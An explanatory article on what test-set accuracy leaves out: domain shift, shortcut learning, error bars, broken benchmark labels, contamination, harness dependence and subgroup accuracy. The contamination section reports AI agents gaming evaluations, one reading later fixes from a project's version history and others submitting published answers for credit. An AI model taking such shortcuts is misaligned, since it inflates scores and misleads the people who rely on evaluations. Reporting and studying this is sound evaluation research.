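# What test-set accuracy does not show about a neural network, especially outside its training domain

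## What a test-set score says and what it leaves out

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers give it many inputs along with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. Matching the training examples is weak evidence that the network has learned the task, since a program could do that by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some examples, called the test set, and measure the percentage that the finished network gets right. Most people first hear about a network through this score, for example that it is 90% accurate.

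Test-set accuracy is a real but fairly narrow measurement. Two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs, follow different rules, and perform very differently on inputs from a new source. How much we can conclude from the score depends largely on where the test examples came from.

### Training and held-out testing

A model is a trained network, or any other program that turns inputs into answers. Developers score it on a test set, which consists of examples with known answers that they keep out of training. They usually split the data into training and test sets at random. They can do anything with the training set, but they rank models on the test set. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls this procedure "one simple trick" in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

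Scoring goes item by item. A right answer counts 1 and a wrong answer counts 0, and aggregate accuracy is the mean of these ones and zeros over all $n$ test items:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers agree. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical analysis of such tests, instead expresses the score as an average of per-item errors, so 90% accuracy is an error of 10%.

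Test-set accuracy is a mean, so it doesn't show which items the model got wrong. It also gives every item the same weight, $1/n$, even when some mistakes matter more than others. Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* gives an example from web search. Users may forgive mediocre results for "apple pie recipe", but someone who types "youtube" wants one particular site and will lose trust in a search engine that misses it.

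Why should a score on a few thousand items hold for any others? The reasoning is the same as for an opinion poll. If the test items are a random sample from some population of inputs, accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy over the whole population, and the two draw together as the sample grows. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are jointly sufficient for this:

- The test items are independent of the model, which among other things rules out training on them.
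- They are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
- There are enough of them.

Hardt and Recht (2021) show in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that the likely gap between accuracy on the test sample and accuracy on the population it was drawn from shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items, so four times as many items halve the gap. A confidence interval estimates the size of the gap for a given test.

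A random split draws the training set and the test set from the same pool, so the test set represents only the population behind that pool. The score therefore estimates how well the model will do on more data from the same source. Hardt and Recht write that this kind of generalization is "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources."

MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, was made from data collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hardt and Recht recount that the original training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting the data again. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, but that figure is for data in which both employees and students appear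 in the training and test sets. A test on the unshuffled data would instead have measured how well a model trained on the employees' digits reads the students' handwriting.

### Domains, shifts and shortcuts

A domain is the source or population from which inputs come, such as one hospital, one writing style or one type of task. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-domain, and inputs from a different source are out-of-domain. Many papers call the latter "out-of-distribution". Usage varies, so each paper's definitions are worth checking. In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) uses "out-of-domain" only for cases where the rule linking inputs to answers has itself changed, and notes that other authors use these terms in differing and overlapping ways.

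*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten real-world datasets in which each example is labelled with its source, or domain. The domain is the hospital for tumour detection in tissue slides, the camera for wildlife photographs (there are 323 cameras), and the customer who wrote the review for product reviews. Developers can rarely collect training data from every hospital or camera, so a model in use will soon receive data from some that were not in its training set.

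Distribution shift is the wider term. It covers any difference between the distribution of training inputs and labels (a label is the recorded right answer) and that of the inputs and labels that the model meets later. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains,

$$P = \sum_{d} q_d P_d$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of data within domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the total. A shift is then a change in the shares. A new hospital is a domain whose share was zero in training. But the shares can also move among domains that were there all along, and this is easier to overlook, because nothing unfamiliar turns up. Ng imagines a speech recogniser whose training and test sets both include only a few British speakers. It does badly on them, and its average stays high because they are few. Then the product becomes popular in Britain, and accuracy plummets.

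The correct labels can also change while the inputs stay the same. A model trained to predict house prices will become inaccurate after inflation, because the same houses now sell for more.

Some shifts between training and test domains barely reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues left some datasets out of their collection for this reason, even though the domains really differed. How much accuracy drops depends a good deal on the rule the model has learned. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training domain because of a spurious correlation, meaning one that may not hold elsewhere. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can label cows well by detecting grass, but this rule fails when the cow is on a beach.

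*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many such cases. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. It could then use how common pneumonia was at that hospital to estimate reasonably well whether a patient had it, with little information about the lungs.

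As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this problem: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. A randomly split test set has the same arrangement, so all three rules work on it, and adding more test pictures of that kind could not show which one the network had learned. The network had learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and object. They add that a different type of network, a convolutional one, could not have used this shortcut because of its design, so the rule a network learns does not depend on the data alone.

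### Two models, one score: a constructed example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 animal pictures, 950 with the animal's usual background and 50 with an unusual one. Model A classifies each picture by the animal's shape, while Model B uses the background.

| | Usual background (950 pictures) | Unusual background (50 pictures) | All 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (shape) | 855 right (90.0%) | 45 right (90.0%) | 900 right (90.0%) |
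| Model B | 900 right (94.7%) | 0 right (0%) | 900 right (90.0%) |

The models look equally good if you see only the last column. Now suppose that both are used where half the pictures have unusual backgrounds, and that each model's accuracy on each kind of picture stays the same. Model A still gets 90% right. Model B gets 94.7% of the pictures with usual backgrounds right and none of the others, so its overall accuracy is 47.4%.

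If $u$ is the share of pictures with unusual backgrounds, A's accuracy is 90% for any $u$, and B's is $94.7\% \times (1-u)$. The two models tie at $u = 0.05$, the share in the test set, so the tie depends on the mix of pictures as much as on the models. With no unusual backgrounds, B would be ahead by almost five points, and a developer choosing by score would pick the model that ignores the animal.

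In this example, only the proportions of two kinds of picture changed, and the test set already contained both kinds. The test results therefore included the counts needed to predict B's sharp drop in accuracy, but averaging hid them. Accuracy in a wholly new domain, such as pencil drawings or infrared images, would be harder to predict. The table provides no evidence about it, and A's 90% could fall too.

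### Four claims that people base on one score

Ng's letter includes a short exchange that he says he has heard too often. An engineer reports that the system did well on the test set. The product manager answers that it doesn't work for the application, and the engineer repeats that it did well on the test set. Both may be telling the truth, because they are talking about different claims. At least four are in circulation:

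1. On data like the test data, the model will be right about 90% of the time.
2. The model is better than another one with a lower score.
3. The model has a certain ability, such as recognising animals.
4. The model will behave about as well somewhere else.

Held-out testing was designed to support the claim about similar data, and under the three conditions given earlier it is enough to do so, even if nobody knows how the model arrives at its answers. In the constructed example, the claim is true of both models, including the one that looks only at backgrounds. But the claim is about average accuracy, so B's 90% is no guide to whether B will classify a particular picture of a cow on a beach correctly.

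Held-out testing can also show that one model is better than another, if "better" means "makes fewer errors on data from this source". One fresh test set can be used to evaluate many models. Hardt and Recht show that the possible error of the estimates grows only slowly with the number of models, provided that nobody chose the models based on that test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka extend the point to comparisons of training methods and network designs. But the ranking can change on data from another source. In the constructed example, whether A or B is better depends on whose pictures they have to label.

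Claims about ability need more than statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the test problem capture the intended task, that the data represent the relevant classes, and that the scoring rule reflect success at the task. They use ImageNet, an influential collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to show how a scoring rule can go wrong. Its yearly competition counted an answer as correct if the recorded label was among the model's five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct. Guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as an error, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street. A larger test set would not fix this, because the problem is the scoring rule. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it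 is named for. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the field has often treated specific, finite tests as measures of general ability.

Most buyers and users probably care about how a network performs on data from other sources, which held-out testing on a random split does not show by itself. That evidence has to come from other data, and accuracy can drop even when those data look almost identical to the original. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, although their ranking stayed the same. If accuracy drops that much on a deliberate imitation of the original data, a score of 90% at one hospital is weak grounds for expecting 90% at the next.

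### Why the single number persists

Cost is one reason to use a held-out test set. A large fresh sample would be the best test of a model, but Hardt and Recht point out that collecting one for each model is too expensive in most applications. Splitting an existing dataset once costs almost nothing, and every later model can use the same split.

A shared split also lets researchers in different places compare their results. Around 1960, Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs mailed Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs a package of punch cards with 1,800 scanned letters and digits from 50 writers. Bledsoe used 40 writers for training and 10 for testing, possibly the first such split in the field, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation then used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht argues more generally that evaluations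 must become quantitative if they have to be legible and fair to everyone involved, and that they end up reporting the average when they have to cover many situations.

Test-set scores have been useful. In the 1980s, when American funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence because it often promised more than it delivered, the defence research agency DARPA tied a speech-recognition programme to scores on shared test data. Funders could then see progress from year to year, and researchers who had at first objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The reported error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and the methods behind the improvement spread through the field. Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of such tests but still calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He also notes that technology chief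 executives now cite their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders, who presumably have little interest in how a model would do on more questions of the same kind.

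## Checking the score before interpreting it

Before interpreting a score of 90%, it helps to check whether a second team that tested the same model carefully would also get about 90%. The score can be misleading because the test set is small, the answer key or scoring code is wrong, test items were in the model's training data, or the result depends on the software that runs the test. Checking for these problems can take anything from a short calculation to a second run of the whole test.

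Most recent measurements of these faults concern language models, which are networks that produce text, and agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Developers usually score both on benchmarks. A benchmark is a published test set and its scoring rule.

### Sampling error

The test items are a sample, so the score would have come out somewhat differently with other items from the same source. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For items that count as simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

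$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of items. For 90% on 1,000 items this is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000} \approx 0.0095$, or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about ±1.9 points. The score is therefore compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 88.1% to 91.9% in the population behind the test set. With only 100 items, the interval would be ±5.9 points.

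The formula holds only if the items are independent, and often they aren't. Reading tests tend to have several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get more than one of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage are therefore weaker evidence than ten about different passages. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Published error bars may often be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model testing are 40% to 60% too small.

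Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over many runs shrinks the prediction noise but leaves the data noise untouched. This matters because researchers sometimes run a test several times and report the spread between runs as the error bar. Suppose that two models always give the same answers, and that one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Reruns would show no spread at all. But the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about 5, so a lead of two questions is no reason to prefer either model. (Variation between training runs can add to the prediction noise too, but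 it shows up only if someone trains the network more than once.)

### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose Model C gets 900 of 1,000 items right and Model D gets 920. If each model had been tested on a different set of items, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{SE_C^2 + SE_D^2}$, or about 1.3 points. D's lead would be 2.0 ± 2.5 points (95% confidence interval), which could easily be due to chance.

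However, both models answered the same items, and only the items on which they disagree contribute to the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only C got right and $c$ the number that only D got right. The standard error of the difference is then

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same two scores can give quite different results:

| | Only C right | Only D right | D's lead, with 95% interval |
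|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly fail on the same items | 10 | 30 | 2.0 ± 1.2 points |
| The models mostly fail on different items | 70 | 90 | 2.0 ± 2.5 points |

McNemar's test, a standard method for such data, treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 90 to 70 about 13% of the time. So D is very probably better on data from this source in the first case, but we can't tell in the second. The two overall scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

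Similar models tend to fail on the same items, so the gain from comparing them item by item is usually worth having. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The item-by-item test needed fewer items for every pair, and the median reduction was a factor of 2.15. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing and by 8 points with it. If the testers also average over many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

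Comparing many models on a leaderboard can also produce false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two of those comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, recommends correcting for every pair, including those the researchers don't plan to report. The library also estimates how many items a test needs before researchers run it. By the usual approximation, an unpaired test needs about 3,200 items to detect the difference between 90% and 92% accuracy four times out of five, far more than most of the benchmarks in this section contain.

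### Wrong labels and broken scoring

A large test set does not help if the answer key is wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. Automated tests hidden from the model then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed those they considered faulty.

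Some faults survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch with another name for the function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description covered a single fix, while the tests checked three.

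The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it selected because they were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in this way. Selecting hard tasks tends to catch tests that reject good patches, which make a model fail, and to miss tests that accept bad ones, which let it pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers the second kind of fault. METR, which evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review AI-written patches from three projects, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the tests. Maintainers can turn down a patch for poor style as well as for errors, so their approval is a stricter standard than correctness.

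OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the public tasks are broken. The closer review left out the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the real share may be higher.

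The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, even though 30% of the tasks were broken. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the researchers' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and a model may pass others by guessing or remembering the original solution. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and there is no simple way to correct for them afterwards. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders can't rescore models on the sound tasks alone.

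Scoring software can also fail in much cruder ways. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They examined every stage from the questions to the final average, changed one setting at a time where they could, and identified 15 recurring types of fault. One benchmark's software cut off each answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so the software recorded a blank answer. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

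Cases that extreme are not typical. When Berriche and colleagues changed the rule for finding the answer in a model's text, one score moved by 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. Their results apply only to the benchmarks they audited.

A broken scorer often makes a capable model score near zero or far below similar models. To check for this, researchers can read a sample of the raw outputs, including some that the software marked correct, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* for 150 tasks that require a model to call a software function with the right inputs. Malformed output accounted for 30% of failures by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and less than 1% of failures by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

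Wrong labels are harder to spot. One method is to look for items where most models disagree with the answer key. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions this way, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 wrong labels and rejected 653 of the suspected errors. Model disagreement is therefore useful for choosing which items to check, but too unreliable to justify changing the key without checking.

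### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. A model trained on contaminated data may get an item right by recalling the answer, which is no evidence of how it will do on new items. SWE-bench is particularly prone to contamination because its tasks come from public code that many model developers also use for training.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could vary its approach. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or details of the description word for word. Gemini did so for one task when GPT-5 had supplied only the task's identifier. Because GPT-5 had the official solutions, another model checked the strongest cases for whether GPT-5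 had given too much away. The experiment is good evidence that these models' training data included some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points that added to their scores.

Success on a task that should be nearly impossible is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that this setting was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

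Testers can also compare accuracy on exposed and unexposed items. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that used two sets of programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Recall may not fully explain these gaps, since problems with many near-copies online could also be easier. LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, groups problems by date instead. This lets outsiders who know only when a model's training ended check for a sharp drop in accuracy on later problems, which suggests contamination.

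Agents can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The testers had left it access to each project's complete version history, including later changes, and the model looked up the fixes there.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, searched for such cases in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They had a language model judge the runs and confirm a case only if an unintended shortcut was available, the agent used it, and the scorer gave credit for the result. In one task, for example, the agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, an arrangement of comparisons that puts any list in order. The agent submitted a published design with 60 comparisons, showed no sign of having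 searched for a design itself, and got full marks.

The researchers report evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of the runs on the Frontier Science benchmark and in 66.7% of the tasks on another benchmark, AutoLab. Where they could compare the score with one obtained without the shortcut, the two differed by between 0.45 and 1.00, out of a maximum of 1. These differences come only from cases where a shortcut succeeded, so a benchmark's average score could be inflated by much less.

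The most reliable remedy for contamination is to write new items and keep them private. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive text that lets developers find the test files and filter them out of training data. Agents need a test environment without the answers, which may mean removing version histories and restricting web access. If only part of a benchmark is uncontaminated, Ganhotra wants the score on that part published next to the overall score.

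### Repeated use of one test set

A test set can also become less informative with use, even if no item enters the training data. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 90% right in the population, and scores them all on the same 1,000 items. Their scores will differ by chance. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, or about 91.8%. With 100 versions, the best score would average about 92.4%. Real versions of one model share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the ordinary confidence interval for the best version's score doesn't account for it.

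A whole research field can tune its models to a public benchmark, as hundreds of teams keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest. Hardt and Recht's reassuring result about testing many models on one test set does not cover this case.

If a team uses its test set to choose between versions of a model, the chosen version's score can be too high. A lower score on new items from the same source is a sign of this, but not proof, because slight differences in how people collect the new items can also lower the score, as may have happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The standard precaution is to set aside a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, use it for all choices between versions, and score only the final model on the test set. A team that has already used its test set to make choices needs new items for the final test.

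### Dependence on the harness

A harness is the set of prompts, tools, limits and scoring code that testers use to run a model. It may matter little for simple tests. The research organisation Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, varying the prompt and the amount of randomness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives average scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

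The effect is much larger for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, the software that operates an agent and supplies its tools, moved the score by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If two companies test their agents with different scaffolds, a five-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is better. Scores may also be based on different tasks. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for two of its models, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is based on 484.

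A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. GLM-4.6, an open model that many companies offer, got about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and less than 40% through others, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI traced the low scores to failed requests and cut-off answers, among other problems. In this experiment it counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally does not do.

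The largest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares a model's efficiency with that of human players, so it isn't an accuracy in the strict sense. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories instead of discarding them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

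| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores under the two harnesses are 62.7% and 99.9%, although those runs also used different levels of reasoning effort. With maximum effort under both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. Astra scored far higher with no reasoning under one harness than with maximum reasoning under the other.

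News reports soon compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and acknowledges that TNW had published the same comparison. On the same harness, the figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues for testing a model with the settings OpenAI's customers use. The official harness had deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its argument is a good one for people who will use the model with those settings. ARC Prize keeps the Standard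 harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and it now reports scores from both harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users but rejects harnesses built around the benchmark.

To compare models, testers should run them all under one harness, and to predict how a model will do in a product, they should use that product's settings. Using a common harness can change rankings. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Testers can check a new harness by first running it on a model with a well-established score, and they should publish the settings with the result.

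### What a reproducible score establishes

If a score passes all these checks, another team with the same model, the same harness and fresh items from the same source should get about the same number. But a reproducible score can still describe the model poorly. In the animal-picture example, the scores of Models A and B could both pass every check, even though Model B ignores the animals.

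## Breaking the average down by subgroup

A score that passes every check in the previous section is still an average, so the next step is to calculate it separately for each subgroup. A subgroup, which some papers call a slice, is a part of the test set whose items share some property, such as scans from one hospital or photographs taken at night. Splitting the results is easy if someone has recorded the property for each item. Deciding which properties matter and collecting enough items in each subgroup are harder.

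### Aggregate accuracy as a weighted average

Put every test item in exactly one subgroup. Suppose subgroup $g$ holds $n_g$ of the $n$ items and the model gets a share $a_g$ of them right. Adding up the right answers and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{n}$$

so aggregate accuracy is the average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by subgroup size. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write a model's overall error in the same way, with each group's share of the population as its weight.

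If accuracy on one subgroup changes, overall accuracy changes by only $w_g$ times as much, where $w_g$ is the subgroup's share of the test set. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of the test set, going from all right to all wrong lowers overall accuracy by one point. On a 1,000-item test with 90% accuracy, sampling error alone is about ±1.9 points, so a one-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

The formula also implies that a model with 90% accuracy could have failed on every item of any subgroup that makes up 10% of the test or less. More generally, a total accuracy $A$ rules out complete failure only in subgroups whose share $w$ of the test is larger than $1-A$. Accuracy in those subgroups must be at least $(A-(1-w))/w$. If the total is 90%, for example, accuracy on any half of the test must be at least 80%.

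### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest subgroup accuracy, $\min_g a_g$. It does not depend on subgroup size, so a subgroup of 50 items counts as much as one of 5,000. Researchers often report it alongside average group accuracy, which is the unweighted mean of the subgroup accuracies.

Both numbers depend on the choice of groups. A subgroup's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so if you split it, at least one part will do no better than the whole. Worst-group accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same as you split the groups further. With one item per group, it would be 0% for any model that makes at least one mistake. Worst-group accuracies are comparable only if they use the same groups.

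Much of the research on this measure uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. After ordinary training, a network averaged 97.3% accuracy with the groups weighted by their share of the training set, but 60.0% in the worst group. A group with 1.2% of the images and a 40% error rate lowers the weighted average by only about half a percentage point.

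Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, Group DRO, trains the network to reduce its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, in whichever groups it currently handles worst. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2023 that retraining only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group, works about as well and takes less computation. This suggests that the ordinarily trained network had learned to detect features of the birds too, but gave the background too much weight.

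Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested these remedies and others with much less data. In their simplest task, Squares, a network must tell whether a small red square is bright or dark. In 98% of the training images, the brightness of the background also gives the answer away. The training set had 800 images and the validation set had 200, with the same correlation. The test set had 400 images from each of the four groups. They built three more datasets with equally strong cues, and left a fifth, of ovarian follicles, as it was. Ordinary training gave these results:

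| Task | Misleading cue | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy on the test set | Worst-group accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Colour cast of each hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
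| Maturity of follicles | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

A model that used only the background would get 98% on the Squares validation set, and the trained network got 97.5%. Delzer and Bender deliberately made the correlations in the first four datasets extreme, so such large gaps are probably unusual. But the correlation in the follicle data is natural, with size matching maturity in about 82% of images, and worst-group accuracy was still below 50%.

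Some remedies worked much better than others. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Squares only from 1.8% to 4.8%, partly because there were just eight training images from each minority group and the network already classified them correctly. The most successful method on Squares reached 88.3%. It alters images so that the network's answer changes, then has an expert (here, a second network) check whether the correct answer changed too. If it did not, the method adds the altered image to the training data.

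### Hidden stratification

The researchers in these experiments knew their groups in advance, but an important group can also be hidden within a single label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, describes this problem. If a dataset has one label for all cancers of some organ, a model that detects most of them may consistently miss a rare and aggressive type, and the test results won't show this because nobody recorded the type.

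One of their cases was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a large public collection of chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and most of the X-rays labeled as pneumothorax showed one. The researchers noted which images had a drain and scored a network separately on cases with and without one. They measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The cases without a drain are mostly patients whom doctors have not yet treated, for whom an automatic warning would be most useful.

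Later work found that gaps between groups vary widely. Gourabathina and colleagues trained ordinary networks on two sets of hospital records. In a registry of heart patients, grouped by age and gender, average accuracy was 95.1% and accuracy in the worst group was 93.3%. In intensive-care records, grouped by race and gender, the figures were 80.0% and 72.1%. A network with a high average can therefore perform fairly evenly across groups, but you have to check each group's accuracy to find out.

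### Choosing the subgroups

The easiest subgroups to start with are those already in the records, such as hospital, camera, language or age. Combining attributes often helps, because a model can do well for women overall and for older patients overall but badly for older women. If you suspect a shortcut, you can group examples by both the correct label and the suspected cue, as Delzer and Bender did. The model's accuracy on the groups where the cue points to the wrong label will show whether it depends on the cue.

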